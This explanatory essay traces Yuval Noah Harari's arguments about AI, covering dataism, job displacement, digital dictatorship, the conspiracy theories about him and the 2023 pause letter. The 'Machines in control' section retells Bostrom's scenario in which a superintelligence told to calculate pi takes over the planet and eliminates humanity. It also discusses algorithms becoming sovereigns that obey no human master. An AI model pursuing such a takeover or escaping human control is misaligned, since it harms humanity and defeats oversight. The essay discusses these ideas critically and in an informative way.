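# Yuval Noah Harari on artificial intelligence: from Homo Deus to Nexus and after

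## Homo Deus: dataism and the fear of superfluous humans, 2015 to 2017

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and a prominent public voice on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as a medieval military historian and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to the historian Ian Hesketh's *A Big History of the Future*, in the Sydney Review of Books, he later turned to history on the longest scale so that detail would not distract him from what he thought important. The first result, *Sapiens*, made him famous. Its admirers, according to Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, include Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, and his books have sold more than 50 million copies. The thesis most readers remember is that humans dominate the planet because shared stories let huge numbers of strangers cooperate. Harari calls gods, nations,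 money and companies fictions because they exist only in shared belief.

The sequel, *Homo Deus*, came out in Hebrew in 2015, in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017. It begins by claiming that humanity has largely brought famine, plague and war under control and will now pursue immortality, happiness and godlike power over life. (The writer David Berlinski, in *Inference* (2018), answered with a long list of twentieth-century famines.) Harari sees three routes to that power: biological engineering, the merging of bodies with machines, and the creation of entirely inorganic beings. The third route is AI, the source of most of the book's alarm about what will happen to ordinary people.

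### Dataism

Harari's case begins with authority, meaning whom people consult when they have to decide something. In a February 2017 talk, the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he described three stages. In medieval Europe authority came from God, so a person in doubt read the Bible or asked a priest. Over the last two or three centuries, authority shifted to the individual through humanism, his name for the belief that human feelings and choices are the highest source of authority. Voters decide who should rule, and customers decide what counts as a good car. If two men love each other and harm nobody, scripture is not a valid reason to object. In the third stage, authority passes from the individual to whoever has enough data and computing power to know people better than they know themselves.

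Harari's example is buying a book. Medieval readers took the priest's advice, while humanist readers browsed and followed their instincts. Amazon now recommends titles by comparing a customer with millions of similar ones, and its Kindle e-reader records which pages the owner reads slowly and where the owner gives up. With face recognition, the device could also register laughter and boredom. Biometric sensors, which Harari in 2017 thought feasible within five to ten years, would let Amazon learn how each sentence affects the reader's blood pressure. A company with that record could advise people on whom to marry or vote for. Its advice would only have to be better than the average human's for people to hand over decisions, as drivers already let Google Maps choose their route.

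Dataism is the worldview that would justify this. *The Religion of Data*, an extract from the book's eleventh chapter, defines it as the view that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value lies in its contribution to data processing. Harari traces dataism to biologists, who since Darwin have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, and to computer scientists, who since Alan Turing have learned to build electronic ones. If the same mathematics governs both, no barrier separates animals from machines, and electronic algorithms should eventually outperform biochemical ones. The columnist David Brooks had already used the word in *The New York Times* in February 2013 for a milder idea, that relying on data can correct human biases and reveal patterns people miss.

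Harari considers humanism weak because, in his reading of the science, people have no free will and no single inner self whose voice they could follow. Prospect (2016) argued that this critique of liberalism attacked a caricature and that he exaggerated the philosophical importance of recent discoveries.

Harari's readers disagree about whether he believes in dataism himself. Battelle Media's *Is Humanity Obsolete?* (2017) presents the line "Homo sapiens is an obsolete algorithm" as Harari's own "money quote". Berlinski called him an apostle of dataism but conceded in a footnote that he is careful to keep his distance from it. The chapter itself supports the footnote. Its harshest words come from an imagined Dataist, who dismisses human experience as "just an outdated biochemical algorithm". Harari tells readers that they may reject the idea that organisms are algorithms, but should know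 that it is "current scientific dogma". McCay (2018) points out in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia* that Harari also calls for questioning the dataist worldview. In Noema's interview *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he denied that he was calling dataism good and said the supreme authority of algorithms might well prove to be a myth, though one people would live by.

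Harari predicts that dataism will spread over "a few decades, if not a century or two". He does not endorse it, and he wants people to examine it first. The reviewer for Public Discourse noticed that dataism combines a factual claim, that living things are algorithms, with a set of values, that data should flow freely and that complex information structures are better than simple ones. Harari does not adopt the values, but he asserts the factual claim himself in his argument about jobs.

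### Intelligence without consciousness

That argument also depends on separating intelligence, the ability to solve problems and reach decisions, from consciousness, the ability to have experiences such as pain or joy. In humans the two had always come together. Harari wrote that computers had grown immensely more intelligent in half a century while making "exactly zero advance" in consciousness. A doctor judges whether a patient is angry by recognizing patterns in the voice and face. Harari expects a machine to do this better, using blood pressure and brain activity as extra evidence, without feeling anger itself.

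Critics disputed the separation on opposing grounds. McCay, a legal scholar, observed that if humans are both algorithmic and conscious, Harari has no evident reason to doubt that a suitably organised machine could be conscious too. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Homo Deus* on Overcoming Bias, complained that the book ignores emulations, software copies of human brains that might well have experiences. Berlinski argued instead that if ever faster computers show no sign of consciousness, then perhaps consciousness is not algorithmic, in which case people are not algorithmic either.

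Harari ends the book by asking whether organisms are really just algorithms and whether intelligence or consciousness is worth more, and he leaves both questions open. His argument about the labour market doesn't depend on the answers, because a hospital will pay for a diagnosis whether or not whatever makes it is conscious.

### The useless class

By the "useless class", a phrase that conspiracy theorists later turned against him, Harari means people who are unemployable as well as unemployed, and who lose political weight as a result. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, rests the prospect on three premises:

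1. Organisms are algorithms, which natural selection shaped over millions of years.
2. The material of the calculator does not affect the calculation. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
3. Hence there is no reason to think that organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never replicate or surpass.

Harari also argues that specialisation makes workers easier to replace. A robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely hard to build, because it would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth, coordinate a hunt and dress wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does much narrower work. Harari reckons that most modern jobs leave 99% of human abilities unused, so AI can take over these jobs without coming close to matching everything a human can do.

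The first premise, that organisms are algorithms, drew the most criticism. Harari defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions, and he applies the term to both a drinks machine and the man pressing its buttons. He attributes the idea to "the life sciences", but Hesketh could find nobody other than Harari who had made the claim. The nearest source he knew was the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes evolution as an algorithmic process, and Hesketh thought it quite a leap from there to saying that organisms are themselves algorithms. Berlinski argued that emotions do not fit the definition, because an algorithm can exist without ever running and can move from one machine to another, while an emotion exists only when someone feels it and nobody can pass on the pain of a stubbed toe.

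McCay's objection bears more directly on work. He borrows it from David Hodgson, an Australian appeal judge and philosopher, who held that people often reason from considerations that do not settle the conclusion. A judge, for example, faces conflicting witnesses and documents that contradict all of them. No formal rule ranks such evidence, yet judges reach sensible decisions. Hodgson thought they did so by consciously taking in the situation as a whole. If he was right, a machine without consciousness would lack a skill that courts, laboratories and architects' offices pay for. Mind Matters (2026) still relies on the same premise, arguing that if humans are not algorithmic, AI will never think as they do.

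Harari had granted part of this in advance. If organisms work inherently differently from algorithms, he wrote, computers may do wonders elsewhere but will not understand people or direct their lives. That concession weakens his theory of authority considerably but his theory of employment only slightly. The hunter-gatherer point still applies to jobs, because a machine that reaches usable verdicts competes with a judge even if it does so by a very different method. McCay admits as much when he allows that Hodgson may have identified a hard engineering problem rather than a permanent barrier. Language models that draft legal arguments and write software have since solved part of that problem. They have also outdated Berlinski's 2018 remark that a general learning algorithm was "not even in sight".

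The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio disputed the second premise in HuffPost, writing that there was no evidence of artificial organisms generating feelings without a living substrate. But he accepted that they can surpass human intelligence. His objection therefore applies only to the parts of human life that depend on feeling, and machines could still replace an accountant.

The third premise is the weakest as economics. Having "no reason to think never" does not show that anyone will build the machine, or that it will cost less than a person. Harari himself says that archaeologists, his favourite exception, are safe partly because their work demands sophisticated pattern recognition and partly because it earns too little for anybody to invest in automating it. His evidence for the premise is mostly examples of experts who said "never" too soon. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard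 Murnane gave truck driving as a job that computers could not take over in the foreseeable future, and ten years later Google and Tesla were working on it.

Harari had a better answer to the usual reply that new jobs replace old ones. He argued that new jobs help only if humans do them better than computers, and he saw no guarantee of that even for programming. Earlier transitions also moved people between jobs that required similar levels of skill, from the farm to the car factory to the Walmart checkout. A 50-year-old cashier who must become a software engineer has to make a larger jump in skill, perhaps several times.

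The political part of the argument draws on Harari's work as a military historian. Twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, built schools and hospitals because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. Armies now rely on small professional forces and drones. If economies also come to need fewer people, governments lose a motive for looking after the majority. Harari worried less about Sweden, which he expected to tax its companies and pay a basic income, than about Bangladesh, whose textile workers could hardly count on Washington to tax Google on their behalf.

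### The forecast for 2033

Harari took his figures on automation from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from computer algorithms within twenty years. He presents their figure for each occupation as the probability that its workers will lose their jobs by 2033: 99% for telemarketers and insurance underwriters, 97% for cashiers, 94% for paralegals, 89% for bus drivers, 72% for carpenters and 0.7% for archaeologists. This probably overstates what Frey and Osborne meant. Their subtitle is "How Susceptible Are Jobs to Computerisation?", and a job can stay susceptible for decades while people remain cheaper or customers prefer them.

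Thirteen years into the twenty-year period, nothing on that scale has happened. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). The United States has more than 150 million jobs, and Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026).

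The strain on employment shows among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

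Harari pictured a cashier who cannot retrain at 50. The 2026 figures point instead to graduates and school-leavers who may not get a first job in an exposed field. That is a different problem and perhaps an easier one to solve, though it may also be how the problem Harari described starts. Nobody can yet tell, and the forecast has seven years to run. A low unemployment rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and whether people are unemployable can only be judged over decades. But the data do rule out a useless class of any size in these three countries by 2026.

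### Machines in control

*Homo Deus* also raises the fear that an AI could take power for itself. Harari took this fear from the debate around the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that people would find it extremely hard to control the motives of a system smarter than they are. In the scenario Harari retells, a corporation builds the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and gives it the harmless test of calculating pi. The system takes over the planet, eliminates humanity and converts the known universe into a computer that calculates pi ever more accurately. It needs no malice to do this, since more matter gives it the computing power to calculate more digits.

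Harari attributed this warning to others. He himself wrote that no robot revolt would exterminate Homo sapiens, and that the species would more likely upgrade itself step by step and merge with its machines. Hanson fairly complained that Harari offers no argument for this.

Two other passages describe a slower loss of control, and Harari seems to have taken them more seriously. In the first, he wrote that once people treat Google and Facebook as all-knowing oracles, these systems "may well evolve into agents and finally into sovereigns". They would first answer questions, then act for their users, and finally make the decisions. The word "agent" became central to *Nexus* eight years later. In the second, Harari notes that the law already treats Toyota and Argentina as persons that can own land and go to court, though neither has a body or a mind. An algorithm with the same status could own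 a transport empire or a venture-capital fund and obey no human master. Harari adds that the gods Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer five thousand years ago. He returned to the point in a speech in 2026.

The philosopher John Gray, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, found its vision striking but thought Harari was wrong about who would bring it about. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Gray argued that governments and powerful corporations would create any post-human species, and that criminal cartels, terrorist networks and cults would use whatever they could get hold of. Harari's text is compatible with this, since in his first scenario for the job market a tiny elite owns the algorithms, but he gives much less thought than Gray does to the rivalry between such owners.

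It is hard to tell how much of this Harari was predicting. He told the Carnegie Council audience that he had outlined possibilities rather than forecasts, and that technology "gives us options". Communist, fascist and liberal states all used trains and electricity, for example, and satellite photographs of East Asia at night show South Korea brightly lit and North Korea dark. On the a16z podcast, produced by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that people could not stop technological progress but could still influence its direction, and gave the civilian economy perhaps 20, 30 or 40 years before the transition. The *New York Times* review, reprinted in the Malay Mail (2017), expressed the hope that the book was indeed not a prophecy. Underdown (2016), reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, doubted that speculation for its own sake had enough substance.

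Despite the disclaimer, Harari did make forecasts that morning. He was willing to stand behind one prediction, that AI would fundamentally change the job market in this century. He also called it "very likely" that Homo sapiens as we know it would disappear "within a century or two" by upgrading itself. Public Discourse noted the same tension in the book, where Harari invites readers to choose their future but describes the war on death as having "irresistible momentum". He seems to have been confident about the direction of change while disclaiming any prediction of dates and outcomes.

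When an audience member asked who would end up controlling the algorithms, Harari answered that humans would very likely stay in control in the short term. Later, he said, the systems might grow too sophisticated for anyone to understand, and even the elite would then lose authority. He thought the first signs were already visible in American banks, where an algorithm turns down a loan and the staff cannot tell the customer why.

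## Hacking humans, digital dictatorship and the conspiracy theories, 2018 to 2022

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari turned from the far future to the present. Lewis (2018), a hostile reader, says in *21 lessons in ugly elitism* that Harari ranked technological disruption with climate change and nuclear weapons as the real crises of the age, and treated the quarrels over populism and immigration as distractions. Lewis called the book "misanthropy disguised as expertise". The New Statesman's reviewer, quoted in New Politics, thought Harari wrote "like an undergraduate struggling to reach the word count".

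The political argument is easier to follow in two shorter texts. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which Harari adapted from the book for The Atlantic, explains how AI might help dictators. In January 2020, he reduced much of his case to a formula in a speech to political and business leaders at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

### The formula

The Forum published the speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). The formula is

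B × C × D = AHH

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data, and AHH for the ability to hack humans. Harari uses "hacking" to mean knowing people well enough to predict their feelings and decisions, then manipulate them, and eventually decide for them. He said the Gestapo and the KGB would have liked to do this to everybody, but they understood too little biology and had too little data and computing power. He said some corporations and governments would soon have enough of all three.

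Because the formula multiplies its factors, the result is close to zero if any one of them is, so a secret police with warehouses of files and nobody to read them learns little. Increasing one factor also makes the other two more valuable. Otherwise the formula is a slogan, since it has no units and Harari names no threshold above which a person counts as hacked. It describes an ability that could be used for good or ill, and Harari mentioned better healthcare as a good use. It also doesn't assume that the machine has aims of its own, because whoever owns the data does the hacking.

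His older example of a Kindle that monitors its reader shows how the factors build up. Logging reading speed involves data and computing power but almost no biology. A camera adds a little biology, and sensors on the body would add the rest. Harari imagined someone who has forgotten most of *War and Peace* by the end, while Amazon has kept everything it recorded and has learned the reader's personality type and how to press the reader's "emotional buttons".

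In 2017 Harari told the Carnegie Council he guessed such sensors would arrive in five to ten years, between 2022 and 2027. That was a safe guess for heart rate. Many people now wear watches that record their pulse, and matching that record to a page of Tolstoy is not a hard engineering problem. The company's next step, inferring a feeling from the pulse, is doubtful.

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan criticized this step in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). An old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster, so a heart rate without its context doesn't reveal an emotion. Faces have the same problem. Narayanan cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose research suggests that even anger and sadness are not universal. This is a strong objection to Harari's claim that Amazon would know the "exact emotional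 impact" of every sentence. It is a weaker objection to the e-reader's commercial use, because the Kindle has some context, including the sentence on the page and the reactions of everyone else who read it. It can also predict the next purchase without knowing what anybody felt.

More broadly, Narayanan calls Harari a "science populist", a gifted storyteller who sacrifices accuracy for sensation. She and her colleagues found many errors. In *Sapiens* he has chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, though the two live in different parts of Africa. In *Homo Deus* he wrote that the era when humanity stood helpless before natural epidemics was "probably over", three years before Covid-19. He supports his claim that dataism has conquered most of the scientific establishment with four books, three of them by non-scientists. These mistakes are a good reason to check his claims, but his argument about surveillance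 doesn't depend on them.

Narayanan's more serious complaint is that Harari accepts technology companies' claims about what they can predict. Employers have screened millions of applicants with software that supposedly forecasts job performance, and she says no peer-reviewed evidence shows that it can. If officials come to believe that algorithms know people better than people know themselves, they will defer to bad algorithms.

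Harari had given her some grounds for criticism. He told the Carnegie Council that Facebook could decide an American election if it wanted to, by finding perhaps 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and working out what to say to each. Facebook may well have known who they were, but he didn't address whether any message would have swayed them. In the Atlantic essay he states as fact that hackers had learned to manipulate individual voters, without saying how many votes they changed.

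Narayanan also overreached when she called the idea of algorithms taking everyone's jobs or ruling the world a "false crisis". She quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who had dismissed machines with cognitive autonomy as science fiction for the foreseeable future. Four years of progress in AI have weakened these claims much more than her point about heartbeats.

### Why AI might favour dictators

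Harari calls the political danger digital dictatorship, a regime that controls its people through constant surveillance analysed by algorithms. In the Atlantic essay he describes democracy and dictatorship as competing ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could process all the information fast enough, which he considers one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

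AI might turn the dictator's old handicap, the desire to hold all the information in one place, into an advantage. Machine learning improves with more data, so a government that ignores privacy and keeps full records on a billion people should have better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. A regime that made everyone hand over their DNA and medical files would gain an immense lead in genetics.

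His working example was the West Bank rather than China. He said Israel had built a prototype of total surveillance there that let surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. He had described it to the Carnegie Council the year before. In his account, algorithms look for broken patterns, such as a man who waters his olive grove every day and one day does something else. Since people cannot organise without communicating, and somebody monitors all of it, the only resistance left is a person acting alone with a pair of scissors.

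The essay also describes a translation failure. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "Good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them". Israeli security forces arrested him and released him when they noticed the mistake.

Harari then imagines a North Korea in which everyone wears a biometric bracelet. A citizen who claps for the leader while the sensors detect anger will be in the gulag the next day. At Davos he told the audience not to expect an exemption, because Stalin's police watched the communist elite more closely than anyone. He also warned that countries could become "data colonies", because somebody in San Francisco or Beijing who holds the medical records and secrets of every politician, judge and journalist in a country does not need to send soldiers there.

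Harari conflates the claim that AI helps a regime suppress its opponents with the claim that AI helps it understand its society and govern it well. Researchers have since examined these claims separately.

There is good evidence that AI helps governments suppress dissent. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese government purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest. It found that officials bought more of it after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* likewise concludes that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. It says the effect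 is greatest in Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric data and phone tracking with risk scores for the Uyghur population.

Censorship has become fast as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes what happened after a clip of Xi Jinping talking about people living to 150 spread abroad. A WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message showed on the sender's desktop, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. (A plain keyword filter could do that much, so the episode says more about the reach of the system than about its intelligence.)

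The claim about understanding and governing has held up less well. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested it on censorship. His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that frightened citizens censor themselves, which leaves less useful information in the data that trains the AI. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which the AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased.

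Harari would fix a weak algorithm with more data, and Yang tried that. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), even large amounts of extra censored data barely helped. Uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar topics did help. A Chinese censor therefore does better with data from beyond the reach of China's censorship, which is close to the opposite of what Harari predicted.

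Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) made a broader version of the case in *Spirals of Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs, arguing that AI can weaken autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost). The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian add in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that rulers cannot escape statistical error, because wherever they set the system's threshold, it will make false predictions that harm them.

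Some data, such as a person's genome, is unaffected by fear, so Yang's result does not undermine Harari's medical example. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) also allows that data from state surveillance can speed up AI research, even as censorship holds back innovation.

The biometric bracelet looks like Harari's answer to self-censorship, because people can control what they type but not their blood pressure. Narayanan's objection matters most here. If a raised pulse during the leader's speech could equally mean anger, devotion or exertion, the bracelet gives the regime one more unreliable signal. An unreliable signal could still harm the wearer. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), published in October, reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continuously for signs of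 instability, sometimes prompts interventions on uncertain, probabilistic results. The Palestinian labourer was arrested because software got two words wrong. A police state can rely on bad predictions for a long time if it doesn't care whether it arrests the right people, so Harari has better grounds for fearing a new Stalin than for thinking that such a ruler would be well informed.

### What had changed since Homo Deus

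Harari had already covered most of this material, including the bracelet, in his talks of early 2017, but in answers to the audience. By 2018 it was his main argument. He now placed the danger in the next couple of decades instead of a century or two away, and he held governments and companies responsible for it.

Harari also insisted that the danger came from the people who controlled AI, not from the machines themselves. He wrote that people should fear AI because it would "probably always obey its human masters", and he saw no particular reason to expect it to develop consciousness. He still thought, as in *Homo Deus*, that authority could shift to algorithms, and he still expected this to happen through convenience. At Davos he guessed that at most one percent of people understood the financial system and that in a couple of decades nobody would.

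Because Harari saw the danger as a small elite holding everybody's data, he wanted to regulate data ownership first, though he admitted that he didn't know how. Unlike land, data can be in many places at once, and nationalising it would curb the companies but strengthen governments that might be worse. He also wanted as much money and time spent on understanding the human mind as on AI. At Davos he asked for global rules, because in an AI arms race every country would say that it could not trust its rivals, and humanity would lose no matter which country won.

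### A welcome in Silicon Valley

Executives at the companies Harari was warning about were delighted with him. Nellie Bowles followed him around California for The New York Times (2018). Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, hosted a dinner party for him, the heads of Alphabet's research division X invited him in, and Jack Dorsey of Twitter praised his clarity of thought. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, found it "insane" that Harari was so popular, given that his argument undermined the advertising model these firms depended on.

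Harari was also puzzled by technology leaders' admiration for him, and it made him uneasy. He told Bowles that perhaps his message did not threaten them, which would be more worrying. He cited a rule of thumb from history that anyone so coddled by the elites must not want to frighten them, and said, "You can become the intellectual entertainment." He thought some of his admirers came to him because the effects of their own work frightened them. He said the technology leaders he had met were generally good people and "not Attila the Hun", and that politicians were worse.

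Narayanan has a less flattering explanation. She argues that Harari makes the rise of algorithms look inevitable by describing it as a stage in human history, when it is a business model that Google invented and Facebook perfected. She contrasts him with the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff, who calls that model "surveillance capitalism", names the companies and is not popular in Silicon Valley. The criticism is only partly fair to the Atlantic essay, in which Harari names Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent and tells readers that they are the product. Still, an executive can listen comfortably to a lecture on the fate of the species. Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware* (2018) sums up his message as a world under "a tiny elite of superhumans", and Hastings's guests may have wondered whether they would belong to it.

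### The clips

In June 2020 the World Economic Forum launched the Great Reset, a vaguely worded set of proposals for rebuilding after the pandemic. Conspiracy theorists took it as proof that a global elite under the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, had used Covid-19, or even created it, to seize power. Because Harari had spoken at Davos about hacking humans and a useless class, they came to see him as an insider who had revealed the plan.

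Harari held no post at the Forum. *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* (Summers, 2023) reports that he gave keynote speeches there in 2018 and 2020, and that a Forum spokesman said he was neither an adviser nor an employee. Even so, the claim that he was an adviser spread beyond fringe sites. Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With “Useless” People* (2022) presented him as a key adviser to the Forum.

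One of the early clips came from Harari's 2018 Davos speech. The comedian JP Sears cut it into a video about Schwab in which Harari appears to announce a plan for "organism hacking". Logically Facts' *False* (2022) found that Harari used "we" to mean humanity, which is learning how organisms work, while Sears framed it as the Forum's elite. In the full speech, Harari warns that digital dictatorships may arise "if we are not careful", and that without rules on data ownership a tiny elite could control the future of life. Logically Facts noted that many conspiracy theorists would agree with his warning against giving governments too much power.

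In November 2023, an Instagram video used another clip of Harari, in which he wondered what to do with people who are "meaningless, worthless" and suggested "a combination of drugs and computer games". A presenter told viewers that this was the plan. *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'* (Malashenko, 2023) traced the words to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published on the website Edge in March 2015, five years before the Great Reset. When Kahneman asked about the social effects of people becoming superfluous, Harari replied that he had no solution, called his answer "just a wild guess" and said that people were already turning to drugs and games to deal with their inner problems.

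The third came from an August 2022 TED interview and spread under the headline "We just don't need the vast majority of the population". One Facebook post said he was "devoted to slaying future generations". In the passage, which the Irish news site The Journal printed, Harari was comparing the present with the mid-twentieth century, when Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers. A few minutes later he called the prospect dystopian and suggested paying people to raise children and build communities.

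The fact-checkers were right about all three clips, but Harari's wording deserves some of the complaints it got. At Davos in 2020 he specified that the useless class would be useless "from the viewpoint of the economic and political system", not to their friends and family. In the Kahneman and TED remarks he omits that qualification and speaks in his own voice. Taken literally, his statement that "we just don't need" most people is also about the early twenty-first century rather than a warning about a later one, and it is false, since the engineers who build AI still need farmers, nurses and bus drivers. A person can object to hearing people described by their usefulness to a ruling class without believing in a conspiracy.

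In December 2022, the website Newspunch claimed that the Forum had declared God dead and Jesus "fake news", again based on remarks by Harari (Haag and Ross, 2022). In June 2023, Slay News claimed that the Forum wanted AI to rewrite the Bible and create "religions that are actually correct".

Fact-checkers disagreed about whether Harari had used the phrase "religions that are actually correct". Snopes examined his speech to the Frontiers Forum and concluded that he never said it, but PolitiFact found it in an interview he gave in Lisbon on 19 May. He said there that religions have always claimed that a superhuman intelligence wrote their book, and that "in a few years, there might be religions that are actually correct", meaning that a superhuman intelligence really would have written their book. He was joking, with a warning in the joke, and was not calling for anything. But a believer could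 reasonably take his words to imply that every existing scripture is a human invention, which is what Harari thinks.

The World Economic Forum invited Harari back in 2026 to speak about AI as an agent. *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the Forum's record of the session, lists him as a guest and a research fellow at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Anyone who quotes that speech as the Forum's programme therefore repeats the mistake of 2022.

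Harari gave his fullest answer to the conspiracy theories in July 2023, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*). He said that he described dangerous scenarios as a warning, and that people then accused him of encouraging those scenarios. He didn't think he could ever prove otherwise. He said most people who believed the theories were not evil, and their fear of losing control over their lives was justified. But he thought they were wrong about the cause, because secret cabals don't gain power and even powerful people blunder constantly, as Putin did in Ukraine. He named AI and climate change as the real threats and said that "the enemy is external to humanity".

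That last point is hard to reconcile with what he had written five years earlier. In 2018 he warned of a human elite with obedient machines, and readers whom the Atlantic essay left worried about powerful people with too much data had understood it correctly. The conspiracy theorists added the claim that there was a secret plan and that Harari was part of it.

In the same interview he warned that blaming one group for all evil can lead people to think of exterminating it. The People's Voice turned the interview into an article headed "Dangerous Conspiracy Theorists Must Be Eliminated". By 1 August, according to Kirmani (2023), one tweet linking to the article had 123,800 views.

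## The pause letter and the claim that AI has hacked civilisation's operating system, 2023

Up to 2022 Harari mostly warned about machines that collect data on people. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, worried him instead because it could write. Microsoft and Google were soon racing to offer their own AI tools, as Fortune (2023) reported, and in mid-March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Between 22 March and 28 April Harari signed an open letter, co-wrote an opinion piece for The New York Times and published an essay in The Economist. He also began asking for specific measures, which he had not managed to do for data ownership in 2018.

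### Six months

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly. It proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

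About 31,810 people have signed the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute put Harari's name near the top of its announcement, beside the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its schedule rather than agreeing to a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

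The request would have been hard to enforce. The letter contained no method for verifying a halt and no measure of "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) changed the wording to "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. The letter was more successful as publicity. In September 2025 the institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. That statement has 134,015 signatures.

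### The aeroplane and the survey

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone on board. They wrote that in a 2022 survey of over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from future AI. Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media.

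The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two big machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. To keep the questionnaire short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions, so only 162 people answered the one about humans failing to control AI. Their median answer was 10%.

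Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim that spring and pointed out that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted her in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, added that some of the 81 were students, and called on The New York Times to print a correction. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin calculated a response rate of 4% (162 of 4,271).

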